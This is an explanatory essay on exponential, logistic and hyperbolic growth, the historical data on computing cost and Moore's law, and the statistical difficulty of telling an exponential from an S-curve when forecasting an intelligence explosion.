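# Exponential trends, S-curves and the extrapolations behind intelligence-explosion forecasts

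## Growth curves and the structure of an intelligence-explosion forecast

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s. Many of the writers who have tried to date the event extend the growth of computing, which has been roughly exponential for decades, until a machine matches the processing capacity of a human brain. Critics reply that exponential growth in the real world eventually slows and levels off, tracing an S-curve, and that an observer who sees only the early part can mistake it for growth without limit. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the shapes of three curves.

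### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let x be a quantity, such as the computing speed that a dollar buys, and let t be time in years. Then dx/dt is the amount by which x is growing per year at a given moment.

Growth is exponential when that amount is proportional to x itself:

dx/dt = rx

A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at rate r reaches x₀e^(rt) after t years, and it doubles about every 0.69/r years. Ed Felten, of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two everyday examples in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: a bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23.

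The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of room:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expands the equation into an exponential growth term, rx, minus a second term, rx²/K. The second term represents an effect such as overcrowding, which is negligible at first but eventually offsets the growth. An epidemic follows roughly this course because the virus eventually runs out of people to infect. The quantity grows by more each year until it reaches the inflection point, at half the ceiling, and by less each year after that.

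Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential. Its simplest case is:

dx/dt = kx²

Doubling x now quadruples the yearly increase, so the percentage growth rate, kx, rises along with x. The solution is x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and at t = 1/(kx₀) the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Growth proportional to any power of x above 1 produces one, though some other equations with a rising percentage rate do not. As Ord points out, the solution to dx/dt = x log x eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date. "Superexponential" describes any growth with a rising percentage rate, and hyperbolic growth is one variety.

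In the table, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow by about 10% a year (r = k = 0.1). The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (K = 100) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 | no value |
| 40 | 54.6 | 35.5 | no value |
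| 60 | 403 | 80.3 | no value |
| 80 | 2,981 | 96.8 | no value |

After ten years the exponential and the logistic differ by less than 2%. The logistic passes its inflection point in year 46, and by year 60 the exponential is five times as high. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double for the first time, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

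Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a line on this scale shows its percentage growth rate. An exponential is therefore straight, a logistic starts out straight and then flattens, and a hyperbolic curve bends upward until it is vertical. Because a straight line is easy to extend, forecasters may extrapolate too readily.

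### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion came from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which contained no growth curve. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

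*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an earlier and looser version of the argument. Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" development Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, and he guessed that it would come in 1978. The same essay raises the possibility of a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, so that objection is about as old as the argument, though Good thought there was probably no ceiling.

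Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine almost implies that it could design a better machine. An explosion also requires this step to repeat, which Ord notes Good leaves implicit: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The premises don't specify how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. If successive redesigns raised capability by 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, with each gain half the one before, every machine would design a better one, yet capability would never reach 2.4 times its starting level. An explosion requires that better designers find improvements at least about as fast as improvements become harder to find, and whether they would is an empirical question.

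### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers often call the intelligence explosion "the singularity", a word that has caused much confusion. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, three of which need to be distinguished here.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the idea famous with his "law of accelerating returns". People who believe in this kind of singularity expect to predict its date by extrapolating trends.

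Others use the word to mean a future that nobody can predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it this sense. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". Creatures more intelligent than humans would be running events, and people could foresee the results no better than animals can foresee human affairs.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a value in an equation becomes infinite, as in year 10 of the hyperbolic column above. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to do this. Sandberg found few defenders of the idea, if any, and Vinge (2005) told computing professionals that a technological singularity does not necessarily involve anything becoming infinite. Felten, a skeptic, knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, but this is an objection to a view that almost nobody holds.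 Growth models with increasing returns readily produce singularities. Sandberg and Ord both treat them as a sign that the model stops applying, because some factor the modeler left out must take over before the date of the singularity. A hyperbolic equation can still describe the years before that date well, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve.

Treating these meanings as one leads to contradictions. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared accelerating change, the unpredictable future and Good's explosion. These ideas support one another in their modest versions but conflict in their strong ones. A forecaster who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable. The forecaster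 also assumes that the new machines do not change the speed of progress, which Good denied.

### Trend, threshold and feedback

A dated forecast of an intelligence explosion joins Good's argument to a graph, and it has three steps:

1. **Trend.** The forecaster extends a historical trend in computing, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
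2. **Threshold.** The extended line crosses a level of computing that the forecaster judges sufficient to do what a human brain does.
3. **Feedback.** Machines at or beyond that level speed up the design of their successors, and progress leaves the old trend line behind.

In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on that basis, he expected greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The threshold was hardware as powerful as a human brain, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated was ten to forty years away. After that, Vinge expected more intelligent entities to create still more intelligent ones, on ever shorter time scales.

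The steps can fail separately. Computers may pass the brain's processing speed before anyone knows how to program them to think. Vinge allowed for this, expecting the software to take many false starts and the first self-aware machines to need hardware much more powerful than the brain. Machines as able as people may also arrive but improve slowly, because the next improvements are hard to find or need long experiments. The forecast would then be right about the trend and the threshold, but the explosion would not happen. Good's argument concerns only the feedback, so the failure of a particular hardware forecast would not refute it, but without such a forecast it gives no date for the explosion.

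Feedback can also begin before the threshold. AI systems already do part of AI research. Ord's examples include finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks, and helping to write code for new systems. The threshold in a forecast is thus partly a convenience. It marks the point where machines could do all of the research, but their contribution may grow for years before that.

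The S-curve objection is that AI capability will flatten out below the high level a forecaster shows it climbing towards. Scott Alexander responds to it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten whose title uses another word for S-curves. He grants that every exponential flattens eventually, but replies that it need not do so at the moment when somebody happens to be analyzing it. A critic who places the ceiling below the forecast level needs a reason for placing it there, just as a forecaster needs a reason for extending the line past that level.

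The table shows that the delay from an S-curve depends on where its ceiling lies relative to the threshold. With a ceiling of 100 and a threshold of 10, the exponential reaches the threshold in year 23 and the logistic curve in year 24. The logistic curve arrives about seven years late if the threshold is 50 and about 23 years late if it is 90, and it never reaches a threshold of 200. An S-curve can therefore prevent the predicted explosion only if it flattens before the threshold or soon after it, where machines would have matched people but would have little room left to improve.

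Vinge described how the hardware curve might flatten early. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, hardware would remain far short of the brain's computing power, and engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Performance curves would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with some very powerful hardware but no runaway. In the 2005 talk, Vinge said the hardware curve could collapse, level off, or keep growing at least long enough to create humanity's successors. He thought continued growth was the most likely of the futures that did not end in disaster, but he also advised the audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated".

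A trend that levels off may also not be the one that limits capability. Chip speed, for example, could reach a ceiling while better algorithms kept raising what each chip can achieve. Ord lists several ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information available in training data, and any of them might stop progress well short of the limits of intelligence. Ord also describes an intelligence explosion that ends as an S-curve. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster exponential, and finally falls as the system nears its ceiling. In this scenario, people who predict an S-curve and people who predict an intelligence explosion are both right, and the remaining disagreement is about how high the ceiling is.

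Evidence about the trend comes from historical data on computing, attempts to fit curves to those data, and trials of the same extrapolation method on older technologies. Studies of physical and economic limits suggest where a ceiling on the trend might lie, and the same ceiling would eventually stop the feedback. Estimates of the brain's capacity are evidence about the threshold. Measurements of the tasks that current AI systems can complete track capability directly, which reduces the need for a threshold stated in computing speed. The feedback is harder to study. Sandberg judged that records of past technological change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, since the process that would drive it had not yet begun. Mathematical models can show which assumptions produce runaway growth, and long-run population and economic data can show whether a comparable loop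 has ever produced superexponential growth among people. Researchers can observe the feedback itself only by measuring how much AI accelerates AI research.

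## What a century of computing data shows

### Moore's law and its revisions

The trend that most forecasters extend began as a remark about manufacturing costs. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote a magazine article on the future of the integrated circuit, a chip that carries many electronic components on one piece of silicon. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding more made each one cheaper. But beyond a certain number, defects spoiled so many chips that the cost per component rose again. That cost was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Moore's evidence for a trend was a graph with five points. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, and he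 extended the line for a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975.

In 1975 Moore broke the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. The most complex chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same space, for a combined 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts. He thought engineers had nearly exhausted that cleverness, leaving larger chips and finer lines to sustain growth, so he forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would double only every two years. This slower rate became Moore's law.

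Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* documents inconsistencies in this history. Moore's 1965 claim was about the chip with the cheapest components, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chip that anyone could make. As proof that his 1965 forecast had come true, he cited a memory device with 16,384 bits. His own graph showed it with about 32,000 components, his calculation assumed 64,000, and Intel dropped the product within months. The popular version, in which chips double every 18 months, did not come from Moore, who later complained, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." An Intel colleague reached the 18-month figure by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. Small differences in the doubling period compound. Over 40 years, doubling every year gives about 100 million times as many transistors as doubling every three years.

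Tuomi also charted the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors and found that they did not grow at a steady rate. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then jumped because Intel began to put fast memory on the same chip as the processor. A Celeron chip released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because of the added memory.

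Tuomi concluded from this that Moore's law had never been valid, but that goes too far for the two-year version. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, or one doubling every 25 months. A forecaster who applied the two-year rule from 1971 would have been nearly right about 2000 but badly wrong about some years in between.

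Tuomi's point about dates is harder to dismiss. A chip stays on the market for about a decade, and its price changes enormously in that time. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976 but was probably cheapest to make around 1983, judging by shipments. Someone plotting the trend can use either date, and a few such choices are enough to make an uneven trend look straight.

### The cost of computation since 1850

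A forecaster who wants to know when a machine will match the brain needs to know how fast computers are and what they cost, and transistor counts measure neither. The economist William Nordhaus assembled the most careful long series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He measured the speed of early machines by how long they took to add, and that of later ones with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The cost includes the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, and the running costs.

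Linking different tests across 150 years could introduce a large error, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series.

The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the decline came after 1945. The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into ordinary percentages and doubling times.

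| Period | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

By 1985, growth in computing had slowed in each successive decade since the war, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that it had reached the top of an S-curve. The fastest decade on record followed. Nordhaus, who could not explain the earlier slowdown, made roughly the opposite mistake in 2007, when he wrote that the history of computing showed no slackening of innovation. Later data showed that the next slowdown had already begun by then.

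Other series roughly agree about the postwar period. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain in computing speed per dollar every 5.6 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Hans Moravec plotted how many millions of instructions per second $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year by the late 1990s.

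The series differ on the decades before the Second World War. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) credits mechanical and electromechanical calculators with a thousandfold gain in speed over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus finds a gain of perhaps tenfold from the skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, an adding machine made a clerk six times as fast, and in a Tokyo contest in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at addition. The early data are poor. Nordhaus collected information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the prices and speeds of only 12 reasonably reliable. Still, if Nordhaus is right, computing per dollar barely grew for most of a century before starting to rise rapidly around 1944, so the exponential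 growth does not span a full century.

### One S-curve or a succession of them

The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes the simpler of two readings of the record since then. In *The End of Moore's Law*, he declares the law over after fifty years. On this reading, silicon chips followed one long S-curve that is now flattening, and anyone who extrapolates from the steep part will overestimate future progress.

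Ray Kurzweil argues that Moore's law was only the latest in a series of such curves. Under his law of accelerating returns, technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and when one technology nears its limits, pressure grows to find another to replace it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil counts five "paradigms" of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, for instance, they turned to transistors. His chart of calculations per second per $1,000 covers all five paradigms. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* notes that the improvement it shows began long before Moore's law existed as a target.

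Kurzweil also gave the law a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing speed that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Assume that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Both quantities then grow exponentially. If spending on computation also rises exponentially and speeds up the accumulation of knowledge in proportion, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. But the equations include no ceiling. They assume that each addition to knowledge improves computers as much as the last one did, which someone who expects an S-curve denies. The argument therefore depends on the succession of technologies.

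A succession of S-curves can produce something close to an exponential. In a simple example, four technologies each follow a logistic curve with r = 0.5, so each grows about 65% a year at first. Each later one has ten times the ceiling of the one before and reaches its inflection point ten years after it.

| Year | A (ceiling 10) | B (ceiling 100) | C (ceiling 1,000) | D (ceiling 10,000) | Total |
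|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 67 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 676 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,103 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,933 | 11,043 |

Between years 10 and 40, the total grows by a factor of 9 to 12 every decade, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although each technology in it flattens out. Computing speeds per dollar don't actually add up, because buyers choose the best technology available, but the best one at each date rises in much the same way, from 5 to 50, 500 and 5,000. There is no technology E in the decade after year 40, and the total less than doubles.

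To keep the line straight, E needs a ceiling around 100,000 and must be in development well before anybody needs it. It must already have reached about 670 in year 40, when D stands at 5,000 and is still improving quickly, so somebody must pay to develop E through the years when it is the worse product. From that low start, E has to grow at 65% a year, while the total grows at about 26%. If E arrives ten years late, the total stays ten years behind the original line from then on.

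In the past, the overlaps between technologies were long enough. Nordhaus's machines with vacuum tubes date from 1942 to 1961, those with transistors from 1956 to 1979, and those with microprocessors from 1971 onward. But forecasts from past growth are least reliable when the technology changes, and five paradigms give only four replacements. The economist Arnold Kling objected that these don't determine the pace of the next one. He noted that Kurzweil listed several technologies that might follow the flat silicon chip but gave no reason why they should improve at the old rate.

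The irregularities Tuomi found in transistor counts do little to weaken this version of the argument. Kurzweil can reply that Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, and that he extrapolates speed per dollar, which engineers can raise in other ways when transistor counts lag. Tuomi's point about dates does apply, because prices fall for years after a chip's launch. Nordhaus's finding about the years before 1944 is a stronger objection than either, because it means there was almost no exponential growth during the first paradigm.

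### Why the growth lasted

Exponential improvement over sixty years is rare in any industry, and computing had some unusual advantages. A chip consists of a vast number of nearly identical parts, and its output is measured in simple steps, so twice as many parts can perform about twice as many steps. To fit twice as many parts into the same area, engineers need only shrink each one to 71% of its former length and width (0.71 × 0.71 is about a half), whereas carmakers have no similar way to double fuel economy six times.

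Growth in computing had to continue at three levels (chips, complete systems and adoption), and a stall at any of them would have held back the other two. A fast processor achieves little in a computer whose memory or cooling can't keep up, so designers had to remove one bottleneck after another. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), so each generation of chips needs a larger market than the last to pay for the factory. Sales of any single product follow an S-curve, because satisfied users persuade others until few remain to persuade. The industry kept its market growing by moving on to new products and new kinds of buyer.

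Some of the regularity was deliberate. Carver Mead, the engineer who gave Moore's law its name, said it "is really about people's belief system", and Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the 1990s the US semiconductor industry published a schedule of what suppliers had to achieve and by when. Companies could also change the pace. According to The Technium, chip makers moved from a new manufacturing process every three years to one every two to get ahead of competitors. IBM had raised the density of its disk drives by about 25% a year for decades, but in 1990 it ordered its engineers to reach 60%. Belief cannot explain the whole trend, since disk drives were improving exponentially a decade before Moore's article. But the rate of improvement depended partly on how much companies chose to spend, so a forecaster who extends the trend assumes they will keep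 spending, even if each doubling takes more research than the last.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made them faster and cut their power use. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. If engineers cut all its dimensions and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values, C falls to 0.7 of its former value, V² falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. It then uses about half the original power. It also takes up half the area, so the chip produces the same heat per square millimeter as before. Under this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, each generation offered twice as many transistors in the same area, each running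 about 40% faster, with no extra cooling.

Dennard scaling broke down because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off, which made chips run hotter than the rule predicted. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end to about 2004. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose 400-fold between the IBM PC of 1981 and the processors of 2000, from 5 million to 2 billion. It later levelled off at around 3.5 billion.

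Moore's law went on supplying more transistors, and designers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The gain from this depends on the program. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had pointed out in 1967 that if a fraction p of a task must run in sequence, n processors speed it up by a factor of only:

1/(p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10% of a job must run in sequence, a thousand processors finish it less than ten times as fast as one. John Gustafson later noticed that people with more processors often want to handle more data, not finish the same job sooner. When each processor works on its own share of the data, the amount of work done in a given time rises almost in proportion to the number of processors. With the same 10% in sequence, a thousand processors do about 900 times as much work as one.

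Video games have this structure, and so do neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many simple processors that companies first designed for games, became the standard hardware for AI. Kurzweil had written in the early 2000s that flat integrated circuits would reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and that three-dimensional chips would come next. His timing was roughly right, but the chips that followed were mostly still flat, with more parallel processing.

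### Slowdowns at different dates

Whether the exponential has ended depends on what one measures. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using benchmark scores and release prices for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and a separate price series for GPUs. CPU speed on a single task improved more slowly from about 2005, when clock speeds had stalled. The number of tasks CPUs complete in a given time, which extra cores increase, kept growing at its old pace until about 2015. The table compares the doubling times implied by their price data with the older measures.

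| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors (Tuomi) | doubled every 22 months in the first decade | every 33 months from the 80386, every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II |
| Clock speed | rose 400-fold, 1981–2000 | flat from the early 2000s |
| CPU speed per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | doubled every 1.5 years, 2000–2005 | every 3.4 years, 2005–2015; every 21 years, 2015–2022 |
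| GPU speed per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | doubled every 2.1 years, 2006–2015 | every 3.7 years, 2015–2022 |

The 21-year doubling time for recent CPUs is an average over four benchmarks, and one of them makes it much longer. By that benchmark, which times single tasks in decimal arithmetic, computing became about 15% more expensive each year after 2015, possibly because AI had raised demand for such chips. On the benchmarks that count completed tasks, speed per dollar still doubled every six or seven years. Coyle and Hampton also estimated the yearly gain in speed per dollar for CPUs and GPUs combined from 2015 to 2022. They had no data on how much computing people did on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions, which gave estimates from 4% to 21%.

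Speed per joule, the amount of computation done per unit of energy, followed a different course again, doubling every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey (2011), in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, credits this trend with making laptops and other mobile devices possible. The end of Dennard scaling should have slowed it, because smaller transistors had been saving energy as well as space, but a single line fitted to 63 years of data would hardly show a slowdown in the last five.

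The GPU series matters most for forecasts about AI, and it partly supports both readings. GPUs took over when CPUs flattened, much as Kurzweil said a successor would, but progress did not keep its old pace, which was Kling's worry. At Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006, computing per dollar would grow 70-fold in seven years. For GPUs, it grew less than fourfold between 2015 and 2022. The comparison is rough, since Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. Coyle and Hampton also left out the extra speed that AI developers gain by using shorter, less precise numbers, and their data stop in 2022, before most of the chips that run today's AI systems went on sale. The computing power devoted to AI can also grow much faster than speed per dollar if companies buy more chips.

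### Faster than exponential

Over the longest spans the data bend upward. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six historical series, covering data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only the record-setting machines, which traces the best performance available at each date, and fitted a family of curves:

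y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and the sign of λ determines the shape. The curve approaches an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero, and growth is hyperbolic when λ is negative. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the team rejected constant exponential growth.

They could not establish what kind of superexponential growth had occurred. Kurzweil's double exponential fitted about as well as the hyperbola, and so did two exponentials joined at a break like the one Nordhaus describes in the 1940s. These curves nearly coincide over the historical data but diverge widely a few decades later. The hyperbolas gave dates for a finite-time singularity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

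The acceleration also depends heavily on when the data end. The six series come from a collection published in 2006, so they include the very fast growth of the 1980s and 1990s but almost none of the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found after 2005. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the same records in 2006 would have had good statistical grounds for expecting computers to improve faster and faster, around the time CPU improvement began to slow.

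## Can data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

An exponential and an S-curve can fit the same historical record and diverge afterwards, like the superexponential curves that Nagy and colleagues compared. So two people can look at the same computing data and disagree about whether growth is about to stop.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Consider a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that it follows at first. At any date, the logistic stands at:

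x = E/(1 + E/K)

Data can reveal the ceiling K only through the gap between the logistic and the exponential E. The logistic is about 1% below E when E reaches 1% of K, and 9% below when E reaches 10% of K. Even at the inflection point, where E equals K, the logistic is only a factor of two lower.

In the table, the exponential starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The other columns show logistic curves with three different ceilings.

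| Year | Exponential | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 72 | 204 | 255 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 970 | 24,681 |
| Inflection point | none | year 13.3 | year 19.9 | year 33.2 |

The ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand, but in year 8 the curves differ by only 14%, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. An error in that estimate has a more limited effect on the timing of the slowdown. The inflection comes when the exponential reaches the ceiling, K, so a tenfold error in K shifts it by the time the exponential takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings or about 6.6 years. A thousandfold error shifts it by about 20 years.

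An analyst with perfect measurements could still find K, because three exact values determine a logistic curve. Real measurements contain errors, and an error of 10% is enough to hide the gap between the logistic and the exponential until the logistic reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. The analyst must also estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate will close much of the gap. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis gives an example from US oil in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). An exponential fits cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, although by 1951 the total had reached about 20% of the logistic's ceiling.

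Growth rates also make it hard to tell the two curves apart. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by a tenth, so a doubling time of two years has lengthened to about 2.2. In Nordhaus's figures for computing per dollar, growth rates vary far more than that from decade to decade. By 1985 growth had fallen to about half its earlier rate, as it does on a logistic curve at half the ceiling. An analyst who assumed the growth was logistic would have expected about one more doubling, but the next decade was the fastest on record.

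### How uncertain a fitted ceiling is

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the random error on each point and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20% nine times out of ten. The table shows this rule alongside three real series to which Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied the results.

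| Data | Share of the curve covered | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from conventional wells | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| Rule of thumb, 10% errors | 50% | ±20% | 90% |
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |

These percentages hold only if the true curve is logistic. Using them is also circular, because an analyst must know the ceiling to know what share of the curve the data cover. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the share looks too large and the uncertainty too small.

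The fracking forecast shows how this can go wrong. Curves fitted to data ending in spring 2018 implied that total US oil production would fall from about 4.3 billion barrels in 2018 to 2.9 billion in 2025. Production instead rose, exceeding 4.5 billion barrels in 2024.

World population is a more extreme case. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) estimated a ceiling of 9 billion people from twentieth-century data. When he later fitted the whole period since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached in about 2700. He put the uncertainty of that figure at up to 75% because the data covered 23% of the curve. But the six billion people alive in 2000 are only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion, and even the bottom of his range is nearly fifty times his earlier estimate.

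Early fits also err in a predictable direction. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Before the epidemic reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, each fit placed that point close to the time of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level.

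Forecasts of real epidemics have gone wrong in this way. A paper published in July 2020 put the final number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) estimated a final total of 1.76 million cases in the United States, 99% of them by mid-July 2020. Sandberg and colleagues attribute part of the error to later waves that the models left out, but the forecasts were too low too consistently for that to explain all of it. The same bias could affect S-curves fitted to any trend that is still steep, including the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

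Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns of this bias too. After 22 years of fitting two or three S-curves a day, he found that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. When two critics pointed this out, he replied that 18% was within the expected error.

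Some S-curve forecasts succeed. Modis fitted a curve to data up to 1988, and it implied that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths, while other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. AIDS deaths leveled off near that share in the mid-1990s. But ten years later Modis found that the authorities had revised some of the old figures by up to 80%, so the data were less reliable than the result suggests.

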